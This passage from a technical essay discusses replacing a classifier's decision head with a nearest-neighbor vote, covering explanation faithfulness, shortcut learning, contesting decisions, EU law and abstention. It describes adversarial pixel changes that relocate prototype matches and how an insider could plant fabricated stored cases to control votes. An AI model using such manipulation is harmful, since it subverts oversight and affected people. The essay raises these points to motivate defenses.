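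This is not quite a test of a neighbor vote, because the display showed the four closest images for each diagnosis, 28 in all. Clinicians couldn't see whether most of the nearest cases shared one diagnosis, and they had to judge the resemblances themselves. Like PCNN, the display showed rival labels, but it had more than five times as many images and no proposed label to check.

Clinicians may have done better with probabilities because they followed the network, not because they checked its work. Their accuracy was 77.0%, almost the same as the network's own average of 77.7% across the seven diagnoses, as one would expect if many of them simply followed it. Tschandl and colleagues then altered the probabilities to favor a wrong diagnosis. The median clinician, who had gained 9.5 percentage points from the unaltered probabilities, now lost 6.3 points, and experts were misled too. They did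 not repeat this test with retrieved cases. A doctor might notice that the pictures shown with a wrong diagnosis were unconvincing, or might trust the diagnosis more because of them, as people did with the birds.

Showing people similar cases helped much more in a smaller study. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023) asked one expert and eight residents at a Zurich hospital to diagnose 100 lesions each. After a day's break, the participants diagnosed the same lesions again, this time with the six nearest stored images and their diagnoses. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. Participants corrected 224 mistakes and changed 20 right answers to wrong ones. Missed melanomas fell from 21 to 14 out of 64, and other lesions mistaken for melanoma fell from 171 to 81.

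These are large gains, but a simple majority vote among the six images was right 89.2% of the time, so the readers would have done better on average by copying it. Only two of the nine readers, the expert and one resident, beat the vote. The study therefore shows that a good neighbor vote can help doctors who are less accurate than it is, but not that doctors can reliably tell when the vote is wrong. The readers changed 20 right answers to wrong ones, and 12 of the new answers matched the majority, which suggests that the neighbors sometimes misled them.

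There was no control group either, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the lesions a second time. Encouragingly, confidence rose more for correct diagnoses (from 3.35 to 4.03 on a scale from 1 to 5) than for incorrect ones (from 2.72 to 2.90). If similar cases simply made doctors more confident in every diagnosis, the two increases should have been closer.

The two skin studies probably got different results partly because they displayed cases differently. Gassner and colleagues showed the nearest cases overall, so a reader could see at a glance that five of the six were moles. Tschandl and colleagues' clinicians couldn't see a majority. If that explains the difference, doctors benefit mainly from seeing the majority diagnosis and much less from studying the images. A third group who saw the six diagnoses without the images would show whether this is right.

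Research in radiology also finds that retrieved cases help doctors make diagnoses. *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (2025) reports that radiologists were significantly more accurate with a retrieval tool than with their usual reference tools, which gave 55.9% accuracy. An earlier study of lung scans found an effect of similar size, with accuracy rising from 46.1% to 60.9%. Radiologists worked faster with the retrieval tool alone, but more slowly when they used it alongside their other references.

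*Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval in radiology, lists greater diagnostic confidence among the benefits of such tools. That may well help a doctor looking up a rare condition, but it helps a reviewer catch a system's errors only if confidence rises more for right decisions than for wrong ones.

A team can test its own reviewers before relying on them. It can collect a few hundred decisions from the new head, including many known errors, and randomly assign reviewers to see either the label alone or the label with its cases. Both groups should judge the same decisions, so that neither has easier errors to catch. The team should then compare the share of wrong labels each group rejects and the share of right labels it accepts. If the cases only make reviewers accept more labels, both right and wrong, the team should change the display, starting with the nearest cases for the rival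 labels.

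## What the new head reveals and what the encoder still hides

Studying the displayed cases tells a reviewer little about a decision that those cases had no part in. The central argument for a head swap is that they did have a part in it:

1. An overseer needs to know the true grounds of a decision.
2. After a swap to a neighbor vote, the listed cases and their weights are exactly what the head computed the decision from.
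3. An explanation that lists them is therefore faithful.

How much an overseer needs to know about the system's actual basis for a decision depends on the overseer's task. A doctor who wants to know whether a mole is malignant can learn from any similar case with a confirmed diagnosis, even if the system didn't use it. An auditor trying to predict where the system will fail next needs the cases it did use. If a filter removed a comment because it contained the word "Muslim", a list of rude comments would distract the auditor from that fault.

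Anyone can check that the head used the listed cases by recounting the vote among the ten neighbors. Card and colleagues point out that people often look up the nearest training cases for a softmax model too, but those cases only approximate the model's reasoning, because a softmax head never uses them. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) state that explanations fitted to a finished model are never perfectly faithful.

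The guarantee covers the cases and weights, but not everything on the reviewer's screen. ProtoPNet's displays draw a box around the part of the image that matched a prototype. According to *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023), the software stretches the coarse grid of similarity scores to the size of the image and draws the box around the highest tenth of the values. The decision uses only the highest score in the grid. The box illustrates the match after the decision is made, and a different cutoff would give a different box.

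### The objection

The overseer learns which cases counted toward a decision but not why the encoder treated them as similar, because nobody has explained the encoder. The explanation covers the step from $f(x)$ to $g'(f(x))$, while the step from $x$ to $f(x)$ is as opaque as before the swap. Card and colleagues concede this about their own method. Elhadri and colleagues make the same point about prototypes, since nobody can tell from a match whether shape, color or texture produced it.

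Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) make the objection testable in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* They argue that "this looks like that" explains a decision only if the network rates the two things as similar for the same reasons a person would. The network should therefore rate two image patches as similar exactly when a person does. In ProtoPNets trained to recognize 200 bird species, they found patches that the network rated as similar but a person would not, and patches that a person would rate as similar but the network did not.

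### Matches that people can't see

In one experiment, researchers took a correctly classified photograph in which a "head" prototype matched the bird's head. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255 to lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else. The picture looked the same to a person, and the network still classified it correctly, but it now matched the "head" prototype to the bird's stomach. With a ResNet-18 encoder, they could change where at least one of the five best-matching prototypes matched in 99.5% of 200 test images.

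This requires an attacker, and small pixel changes were already well known to fool networks. Training on attacked images reduced the attack's success rate to 34.0%, but it also reduced accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%.

Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment involves no attacker. They saved the training pictures for a random half of the species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as could happen if a team collected pictures from two sources. Compression leaves traces that people barely notice. The table shows accuracy in percent.

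| Encoder | Ordinary training | Half the species compressed, in training and test | Same network, no compression in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

Test pictures of the other 100 species were the same in the last two columns, so the whole drop came from the species with compressed training pictures. Those species make up about half of the test set, so accuracy on them fell by roughly 63 to 72 points. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression as a clue. This probably explains why accuracy in the middle column is higher than with ordinary training, since a clue that rules out half of the species makes the task easier. A team whose test pictures had the same flaw would have seen accuracy improve.

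The explanations showed none of this. They displayed sensible matches between parts of birds, so a reviewer would have concluded that the decision was based on the beak or the wing.

ProtoPNet trains its encoder, so these results don't transfer directly to replacing only the head. If a team keeps the encoder of a classifier that learned from the flawed pictures, the new head will probably inherit the link between compression and species. A general-purpose encoder such as DINOv2 wasn't trained on the bird labels, so it can't have learned that link. But if its representations reflect compression at all, a compressed query will tend to land near compressed stored cases, and the memory will recreate the link. A team can check for this by saving a few hundred queries at several quality levels and counting how often their neighbors change.

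Once someone knows about the clue, it is fairly easy to remove. Hoffmann and colleagues retrained the networks with random compression on half the pictures in each batch, regardless of species. Accuracy on uncompressed pictures was 76% to 78%, about the same as with ordinary training, and accuracy on the partly compressed test set was within two points of that. The similarity scores became steadier, though not completely steady. However, this fix requires retraining the encoder, and it only works against a clue that someone has thought of.

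### Making the encoder's similarity more human

Several research groups have tried to close this gap by changing how the encoder is trained. *PIP-Net* (2023) trains a prototype network on two altered views of each image patch and, as *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes, rewards it for treating them alike. This teaches the encoder to ignore the differences that the alterations introduce. PIP-Net's prototypes correlate with labeled object parts. This correlation doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that PIP-Net closes the "semantic gap" between the network's representations and the image, because a prototype can match the right part of a bird for a reason nobody sees, as the compression experiment showed. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that PIP-Net users often encounter prototypes that mix several features, such as throats and heads of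 different colors.

Newer designs don't reliably do better with human judges. Davoodi and colleagues had people compare 1,156 pairs of prototypes and matching image patches, and every later network except TesNet did worse than the original ProtoPNet. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes that are 17% more similar to the input than those of the best earlier method, but it measured similarity with software as a proxy for human judgment.

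The most thorough attempt, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), starts from existing human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues fitted one model to these judgments, used it to pick the odd one out in a large number of ImageNet triplets, and trained other encoders to reproduce its choices.

On triplets from broadly different categories, the original encoders agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. After training, they agreed 66% to 69% of the time, more often than one person agrees with the majority of the others (62%). One original encoder placed lizards close to plants and fruits of similar color and texture, and training moved the lizards toward other animals. Training also improved accuracy from a single labeled example per class in 32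 of 40 comparisons.

This is real progress, but it helps least when a reviewer has to tell two similar things apart, which is the usual task. On triplets from within one category, DINOv2's agreement with people rose only from 57.7% to about 62%. Even when the encoder picks the same odd one out as a person, it may have relied on different features. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgments vary with context and culture and contain errors, so perfect agreement may not be desirable. For example, an encoder that detects a sign of cancer dermatologists overlook would be worse if it learned to overlook that sign too.

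The full method retrains the encoder, but its first stage does not. There, Muttenthaler and colleagues left the encoder alone and fitted only a linear map,

$$x' = W f(x) + b$$

with a penalty that keeps $W$ close to a plain rescaling, so that most near neighbors stay near. On new triplets the mapped representations matched human choices 61.7% of the time, against a ceiling of about 66.7% set by human disagreement. An engineer could put such a map between a frozen encoder and a neighbor vote. Whether reviewers would then understand the neighbors better is an open question.

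### Leaving the old head in charge

A team can also keep the old head and use past cases only to explain its decisions. This preserves the model's accuracy and keeps existing test results valid. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) traces such pairings, called twin systems, to the late 1990s.

The simplest twin retrieves the cases with the closest representations. A better one retrieves cases in which the same features mattered to the decision. It multiplies each feature by its weight for the predicted class and compares the products, called contributions. Suppose two features have weights 3 and 0.1, and the query's values are (1, 5). Stored case A has values (1, 1) and stored case B has (2, 5). B is closer on the raw features, at a distance of 1 compared with 4 for A. Comparing contributions instead gives the second feature little effect on retrieval,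 because it has little effect on the head's decision. The query's contributions are (3, 0.5), A's are (3, 0.1) and B's are (6, 0.5), so A is closer, at a distance of 0.4 compared with 3 for B.

*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning* reports the percentage of test images for which the label of the single nearest case matched the network's decision.

| Images and network | Raw features | Contributions |
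|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.6 | 99.99 |
| Clothing | 95.2 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 128 features | 81.1 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 features | 78.3 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained encoder | 70.5 | 98.4 |

The agreement in the last column is less impressive than it looks, partly because the experimenters removed every training case that the network had misclassified, so each stored label was also the network's own prediction. Agreement was lower when they left those cases in. The twin also needs the network's decision before it can compute the query's contributions, so its input already contains a strong hint about the answer. It can reliably find cases that fit the decision, but this doesn't show that those cases would have led to the decision. The paper itself describes twins as closer to justifying a decision than to revealing how the system made it. An engineer also can't simply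 use this twin as the new head, because it needs the old head's decision.

A developer can still learn something about the model from its twin. When one network read a handwritten 6 as a 0, its twin retrieved training examples labeled 0 that looked very much like a 6. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) report in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* that such examples made errors look more reasonable to people. That effect is of doubtful value to a reviewer who is supposed to catch the errors.

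### Representer points

A softmax head can sometimes be rewritten exactly as a sum over its training cases. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove this for heads whose training minimized the average loss plus a penalty $\lambda\|W\|^2$ on the weights. When such training has fully converged, the slope with respect to each class's weights $w_c$ is zero:

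$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_c(x_i)}\,f(x_i)+2\lambda w_c=0$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on training case $i$, and $z_c(x_i)$ is the case's score for class $c$. Solving for $w_c$ and substituting it into the score $z_c(x)=w_c\cdot f(x)$ gives

$$z_c(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{i,c}\;f(x_i)\cdot f(x),\qquad \alpha_{i,c}=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_c(x_i)}$$

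Each training case's contribution to the score for label $c$ is its similarity to the query times a weight $\alpha_{i,c}$, which can be negative. With the usual loss for a softmax head, the weight is $(y_{i,c}-p_{i,c})/(2\lambda n)$, where $y_{i,c}$ is 1 if the case has label $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{i,c}$ is the probability the head gives that label.

Suppose $2\lambda n=1$. A training picture of a wren to which the head assigns a wren probability of 0.6 has a weight of 0.4 in the wren score. A picture of a sparrow with a wren probability of 0.3 has a weight of −0.3. If their similarities to the query are 5 and 4, they add 2.0 and −1.2 to the score. A very typical wren, with a wren probability of 0.99, has a weight of only 0.01. The training pictures that affect the score most are often difficult cases, so a reviewer should not expect to see typical members of the class.

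Difficult cases help find faults in the training data. Yeh and colleagues examined a network that misclassified 15 of 181 antelope pictures, 12 of them as deer. The same four training pictures were among the strongest evidence against "antelope" in all 12. Each showed an antelope but was labeled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra.

Many finished models don't meet the conditions of the proof. Yeh and colleagues warn that retraining with the penalty could change a model's behavior, so the new representer points would not explain the original. Instead, they train a new last layer, with the penalty, to imitate the old one's probabilities. On CIFAR-10 this took less than a minute, and the two layers' outputs correlated almost perfectly. The formula is exact for the copy and very close for the original. If the team deployed the copy, that would be a head swap, and the formula would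 be exact for the deployed system.

Even an exact sum has two weaknesses as an explanation. It includes every training case (50,000 for CIFAR-10), and a screen can show only a few. Also, when there are more cases than features, infinitely many sets of case weights would produce the same head. The formula sensibly uses the set that follows from how training ended, but recomputing the sum can't distinguish that set from the others in the way that recounting a vote confirms its result.

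| Arrangement | What decides | Faithfulness of the displayed cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor vote | The new head | Exact, if the reviewer sees every voting case | Often one to three points lower on familiar images |
| Twin system | The old head | The cases fit the decision but did not produce it | Unchanged |
| Representer points, head meets the conditions | The old head | Exact over all training cases, partial for the top few | Unchanged |
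| Representer points from an imitation | The old head | Close for the full sum, partial for the top few | Unchanged |

The objection about the encoder applies to every row, because all four arrangements measure similarity with the same representations. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists dependence on only the last layer's input as a drawback of representer points. The swap's advantage is therefore narrower than the opening argument suggests. It gives an explanation that is both exact and short, and an auditor would give up some accuracy for that. A reviewer who only wants relevant evidence about one case may do as well with a twin.

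### Facts that no head can recover

If the encoder gives two inputs the same representation, every possible head gives them the same decision:

$$f(x_1)=f(x_2)\;\Rightarrow\; g(f(x_1))=g(f(x_2))\ \text{for every } g$$

Suppose an encoder shrinks X-rays so much that a hairline fracture disappears, and 4% of a hospital's X-rays form pairs that differ only in such a fracture. Any head must get one of each pair wrong, so its error rate can't fall below 2%.

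An auditor can look for facts the encoder dropped by searching the memory for cases with nearly identical encodings but different labels. Some will be labeling mistakes, and the rest show where the encoder can't separate cases that people can tell apart. This list is a modest benefit of keeping a memory, since the old head doesn't provide one.

Facts are harder to find when they look like something else. The compression traces were in the representations and affected decisions, but to the reviewer they looked like resemblances between birds. Studying the displayed cases could not have revealed them. Someone had to suspect compression, change it while keeping everything else the same, and rerun the model. That experiment works with any head, including the old one.

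### A swapped system needs its own tests

Similar accuracy doesn't mean similar decisions. Take two heads that are each right on 900 of 1,000 cases with two possible labels. If both are wrong on the same 100 cases, they always agree, because with two labels there is only one way to be wrong. If their errors never overlap, they disagree on 200 cases. In general, the share of cases on which they disagree is

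$$D=e_1+e_2-2b$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the error rates and $b$ is the share of cases that both get wrong. Two heads that are each 90% accurate can therefore disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of cases. If their errors were independent, $b$ would be 1% and they would disagree on 18%.

With more than two labels, the heads can also disagree by choosing different wrong labels, but the range of possible disagreement is the same. For the large DINOv2 encoder on ImageNet, the linear probe is 86.3% accurate and the neighbor vote is 83.5% accurate, so they must disagree on somewhere between 2.8% and 30.2% of images.

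The twin-system experiments give an idea of how often a new head can disagree with the old one. The raw-features column in their table compares the old head with a one-neighbor vote on the network's own features. The two disagreed on 0.4% of the digits but on 19% to 30% of the CIFAR-10 images, even though removing misclassified training cases favored agreement. A vote on a recent encoder may agree more often, because these networks were older and some had further layers between the features and the decision. The result is still a good reason to measure disagreement before deployment.

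Results from tests of the encoder, such as a check of whether compression changes its representations, still hold after the head is replaced. If a test measured the model's decisions, its results carry over only for inputs on which the old and new heads agree. The team has to repeat bias audits and safety scenarios and remeasure error rates for individual groups of users, because the earlier results describe the old system.

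The team can find the disagreements without labels by running both heads on a few thousand recent inputs. People then need to judge only the cases where the decisions differ, since the swap changes nothing in the rest. The team should also check which kinds of input the differences affect. If 10% of comments mention a religion, and a swap changes 3% of a content filter's decisions, all of them on those comments, then the filter now treats 30% of those comments differently.

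## Contesting a decision by changing the cases behind it

However carefully a team tests a swapped system, some of its decisions will be wrong, and the people they affect need a way to challenge them. A nearest-neighbor head has an advantage here because an operator can correct the stored cases behind a decision without retraining anything. For a decision to be contestable, four things must be possible:

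1. The affected person learns the grounds of the decision.
2. The person can dispute those grounds.
3. Someone with authority can act on the dispute.
4. That person or the system makes the decision again on the corrected grounds.

A memory helps with every step. The neighbors, with their labels and weights, are the grounds for the decision. Each neighbor is a record that can be right or wrong, so a person can dispute a specific one, whereas nobody can sensibly argue that a softmax head's weight for feature 1,204 should be 0.02 instead of 0.03. The operator can then edit the record and recount the vote in milliseconds. With a softmax head, the operator would have to correct the training data, retrain, and hope that the disputed decision changed and others didn't. Whichever head it uses, an organization still needs a complaints procedure and a person with the authority to use it.

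### How an edit changes the vote

Take the five neighbors labeled A, A, B, B, B again, and suppose that the system is a comment filter, A means "toxic" and B means "acceptable". Under rank voting, the filter removes the comment by 0.58 to 0.51. Its author looks at the closest stored comment and sees that it mentions a religion but insults nobody. If a moderator agrees and relabels it, the totals become

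$$A: \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.25 \qquad\qquad B: \tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{7} \approx 0.84$$

and the filter restores the comment. Deleting the stored comment also works, because B wins without the closest A, as it did when a search missed that case. Relabeling makes sense when the label is wrong, and deletion when the case shouldn't be in the memory at all, for example because it is a duplicate.

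One correction often won't be enough. If ten neighbors vote seven to three for "toxic" under plurality voting, the author has to show that three of the seven labels are wrong, since two corrections only produce a tie. The operator can calculate how many corrections are needed and tell the author at the start.

The comment's author might instead argue that the memory lacks a relevant case. If the moderator stores the disputed comment with the label "acceptable", it becomes its own nearest neighbor, and B wins by 0.64 to 0.45. This is a human override, but it also influences later decisions on similar comments, whereas correcting a named concept for one input changes only that decision.

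### Editing a large memory

These edits also work at scale. When Geirhos and colleagues added their 64 new classes to an ImageNet memory, accuracy on the old classes changed by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. That is a net change of at most about 20 images out of 50,000, although more individual decisions may have changed, with gains and losses canceling out.

They also edited the memory automatically, by estimating how reliable each stored case is. They classified every training image by a vote among the others and counted how often each stored case contributed to a wrong decision. This takes one pass through the data, whereas measuring each image's effect on an ordinary network exactly would mean training 1.28 million networks. Deleting the unreliable cases raised accuracy by at most 0.1 points, while giving them less weight raised it by 0.3 to 0.5 points across the four voting rules.

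In one example, the five nearest images all looked like sensible matches but had four different labels among them. The two closest had contributed to wrong decisions before, and reducing their weight changed the result to the correct class.

A case can have a poor record even when its label is correct, because cases near the boundary between two classes often appear among the neighbors of inputs from the other class. If harmless comments in a minority dialect lie close to toxic ones, for example, automatic down-weighting could weaken the cases that would help classify the next harmless comment in that dialect correctly. An operator who uses this method should also show people the reliability weights so that they can dispute them.

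Deleting a case removes its vote completely, which is useful when someone wants their data taken out. But if the encoder was also trained on that case, whatever it learned from it remains in its weights. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training the encoder on safe, general data and using the memory for anything that might need to be deleted. Private data could stay in a memory on the user's device.

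### Keeping all real data in the memory

In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) take this suggestion further by training the encoder only on procedural images, which are abstract shapes and textures that short graphics programs generate. The real photographs are only in the memory, so deleting one removes everything the system took from it. They argue that editing a trained network's weights to make it forget unwanted data would not satisfy a legal request for removal, because the editing starts from weights that the data has already shaped.

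The table shows the percent accuracy of a neighbor vote for encoders trained on different images. Places is a collection of scene photographs.

| Encoder's training images | ImageNet | Flowers | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 37.9 | 75.2 | 27.1 | 48.7 |
| Places | 47.3 | 59.5 | 19.1 | 47.8 |
| ImageNet | 68.9 | 83.4 | 55.2 | 64.5 |
| None (random weights) | 1.8 | 11.2 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

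The procedural encoder supports 75% accuracy on 102 kinds of flower, even though it was trained without any images of flowers. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues emphasize the comparison with the Places encoder, which it beats on three of the four tasks. But a team choosing an encoder would compare it with the best one available, and the ImageNet encoder scores 31 points higher on ImageNet and 28 points higher on birds. Complete deletion therefore greatly reduces accuracy on everyday photographs. The loss may be smaller for medical images, where the procedural encoders matched or beat the best results from the benchmark's own paper on seven of ten datasets.

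The procedural encoder's errors also affect contestability. It doesn't group the parts of an object together, so it represented the metal body, dial face and hand of a weighing scale quite differently. The nearest stored image had similar-looking regions but showed something else. With such an encoder, deletion is complete, but people will more often find that the neighbors are nothing like their own case.

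### Finding wrong labels before anyone complains

Complaints reveal a wrong label only after it has harmed someone, but the old head can help an operator find such labels earlier. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabeled a tenth of 1,666 training sentence pairs and trained BERT on the full set. They then ran the model on new pairs and found the nearest training case to each. If that case's label differed from the model's prediction for the new pair, they flagged the case as possibly mislabeled.

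The method found about 122 of the roughly 167 wrong labels (73%). It also flagged about 23 correctly labeled cases, so 84% of the flagged cases were mislabeled. The alternative tested, checking the training cases that the model fits worst, had to cover about 65% of the data to find as many.

The method also found wrong labels that nobody had planted. One pair described a young woman listening to music in a crowd, and it was labeled as if this implied that she had "decided to leave home". After a head swap, a team could keep running the old head in the background to find wrong labels, without letting it decide anything.

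Random labeling mistakes are probably the easiest to find this way. If annotators consistently labeled harmless mentions of a religion as toxic, the old head would have learned the same error, and its decisions would match the neighbors' labels. Finding such errors still requires complaints from people, because those come from outside the system.

An operator who can't check every label should start with the cases the system retrieves most often. When Rajani and colleagues removed the most frequently retrieved 10% of the training cases and retrained BERT, accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing 10% at random. The effect is more direct in a neighbor vote, because a case that is retrieved more often counts toward more decisions.

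### Who else an edit affects

Relabeling one stored comment changes the vote on every later comment that has it as a neighbor. This is often good because the correction also helps people who never complained, but a mistaken edit affects later votes just as easily.

Most edits probably affect few decisions. With their procedural encoders, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that fewer than 0.6% of the stored ImageNet images would change any test prediction if deleted. But a busy comment filter makes far more decisions than an ImageNet test, so more of its stored cases would change at least one decision if deleted. A contested case is also unlikely to be typical, since it has already voted in at least one disputed decision. Before making an edit, an operator with a log of neighbors can list the past decisions in which the case voted, recount the votes with the edit applied, and see which outcomes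 would change.

Some stored cases are private, which makes them harder to dispute. Anyone can read a stored comment and judge whether "toxic" is the right label. But suppose a bank refuses a loan because the most similar past applicants failed to repay. The new applicant can't check whether they really defaulted, and the bank can't simply share their files. A bank employee could recheck those records on request, which protects privacy but makes the applicant depend on the bank to find its own mistakes.

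Anyone who can edit the memory can also influence decisions. Under rank voting with ten neighbors, four fabricated cases that closely match someone's input hold 0.95 of the total weight of 1.60, so they decide the result whatever labels the other six have. Under plurality voting, six fabricated cases are needed to guarantee the result. This is another reason to prefer plurality voting, though an insider who can add four cases can usually add six. It is safer to require a second person's approval for each edit, record who made it and why, and keep the earlier version of the memory.

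### "These cases are not like mine"

Editing the memory can't resolve every complaint. The stored labels might all be correct, and a user whose comment was removed might still object that the neighbors are insults while the comment is a joke between friends. This objection is to how the encoder measures similarity. The moderator could delete the insults, but the same encoder would then retrieve the next-closest cases. If those were insults too, the decision would stay the same, and the filter would have lost good examples of abuse.

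The person can still collect evidence for this complaint. If replacing "Muslim" with "Lutheran" in the comment brings up completely different neighbors, the encoder is giving the religion too much weight. A moderator can then overrule the decision, but fixing the cause means changing the encoder or the way the system measures distance. After a change to the encoder, the operator has to recompute every stored representation, and any past decision might come out differently. Such a fix can take longer than correcting a label, so the operator may make an exception for one person and leave the fault in place for everyone else.

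### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, and its AI Act both deal with these questions. The table shows how three of their provisions apply to a neighbor vote. The last column is an interpretation, since no court has ruled on such a system.

| Provision | Main requirement | Does it apply in December 2026? | Is a list of similar cases enough? |
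|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest certain automated decisions | Yes | No, but it gives the person something specific to contest |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee a high-risk system | No, not before December 2027 | No, but it can help the overseer |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Formally yes, but its practical force is unclear | Only for part of the explanation |

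Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, using personal data, and that have legal or similarly significant effects. They are allowed only if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person affected has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. According to AlgoSoc's legal commentary *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice widened the article's scope in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, so an automated step within a larger process now counts as a decision if it plays a determining role. A bank therefore can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the result of the neighbors' vote.

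The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that this requires an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. A list of neighbors and a simple voting rule come closer to such an explanation than a formula would, but they don't show a loan applicant how income or employment history led the encoder to choose those neighbors. The Court suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. The bank could do this by altering the applicant's income and running the system again, as it could with the old head. Together, the list and such a test would have a good chance of meeting the requirement.

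Under the ruling, if a company believes that an explanation would reveal protected data about someone else, it must give that material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing rights. A bank therefore can't treat the privacy of its past applicants as an automatic reason to refuse an explanation.

The European Commission has proposed a new version of Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the change as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a compromise draft among the member states dropped the proposal to weaken the article. The national governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and will next negotiate with the other EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital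 Omnibus*). The existing article applies until a new text becomes law.

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the people who run a system more than those it affects. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can interpret the output, override it, stop the system and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and essential services, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in certain regulated products. Showing overseers similar cases can help them interpret a decision, but in the bird experiment people who saw the nearest cases accepted two-thirds of the wrong labels. Such a display could encourage overreliance, so a provider should test it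 on real overseers first.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on an Annex III system if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Similar cases may explain the main elements of the system's output, but they don't show whether an employee followed the vote, ignored it or weighed it against other evidence. Article 86 doesn't give the person a right to have the decision changed, so it secures only the first of the four steps. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc sees its main value in cases the GDPR doesn't cover, such as fraud investigations in which an algorithm selects people and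 officials then decide.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists August 2, 2026, as the article's starting date, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't postpone the chapter that contains it. But the timetable postpones until December 2027 the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then, and an affected person could reply that Annex III already lists the uses in question.

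The postponement could also affect when a provider replaces a decision head. Under the amended Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the new duties begin are exempt from them unless their design changes significantly. Replacing the head may well count as a significant change. If so, a provider who replaces it after the duties begin, to make decisions easier to contest, would have to bring the whole system into compliance.

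## Abstaining when the stored cases give too little support

A person can contest a decision only after the system has made it, and by then it may have done harm. If the system can detect when it has little basis for a decision, it can pass the case to a person first. This requires a score that is low when the label is likely to be wrong. With a neighbor vote, two possible scores are how strongly the neighbors agree and how close they are to the case. The two scores catch different kinds of error.

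### Coverage and error

In selective classification, a system computes a score $s(x)$ for each input and compares it with a threshold $t$. It returns its label $\hat y$ if the score is at least $t$, and otherwise it abstains. Chow studied the problem as early as 1957. Two numbers describe the result, where $y$ is the true label:

$$\text{coverage}=P(s(x)\ge t)\qquad\qquad \text{selective error}=P(\hat y\neq y \mid s(x)\ge t)$$

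Coverage is the share of inputs that the system decides, and selective error is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Neither is useful alone, since a system that always abstains never makes a mistake. The right threshold depends on how much worse a mistake is than a human review. If a mistake is 20 times as bad, and the reviewer is reliable, the system should abstain whenever its label has more than a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong.

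On familiar images, counting votes works about as well as using the softmax probability. Nguyen and colleagues measured both for their ResNet-50 encoders, scoring each vote by the winning label's share of 20 neighbors. The table pairs thresholds that give similar coverage, and all figures are percentages.

| Images | Softmax head: decided | Softmax head: right | Neighbors: decided | Neighbors: right |
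|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 72.9 | 94.5 | 72.5 | 94.2 |
| Everyday objects | 61.9 | 97.0 | 61.8 | 96.9 |
| Bird species | 71.9 | 96.4 | 71.5 | 96.7 |
| Bird species | 61.1 | 97.7 | 62.2 | 97.8 |

### Why a confident score can mean little

Both scores can fail on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose a representation is a single number $h$, with stored cats near −1 and stored dogs near +1. A softmax head that scores "dog" as $h$ and "cat" as $-h$ gives "dog" a probability of 0.88 for a typical dog. At $h = 10$, far from every training case, that probability is above 0.99999. The head was trained only to separate cats from dogs, so its probability depends on how far an input is from the boundary between them.

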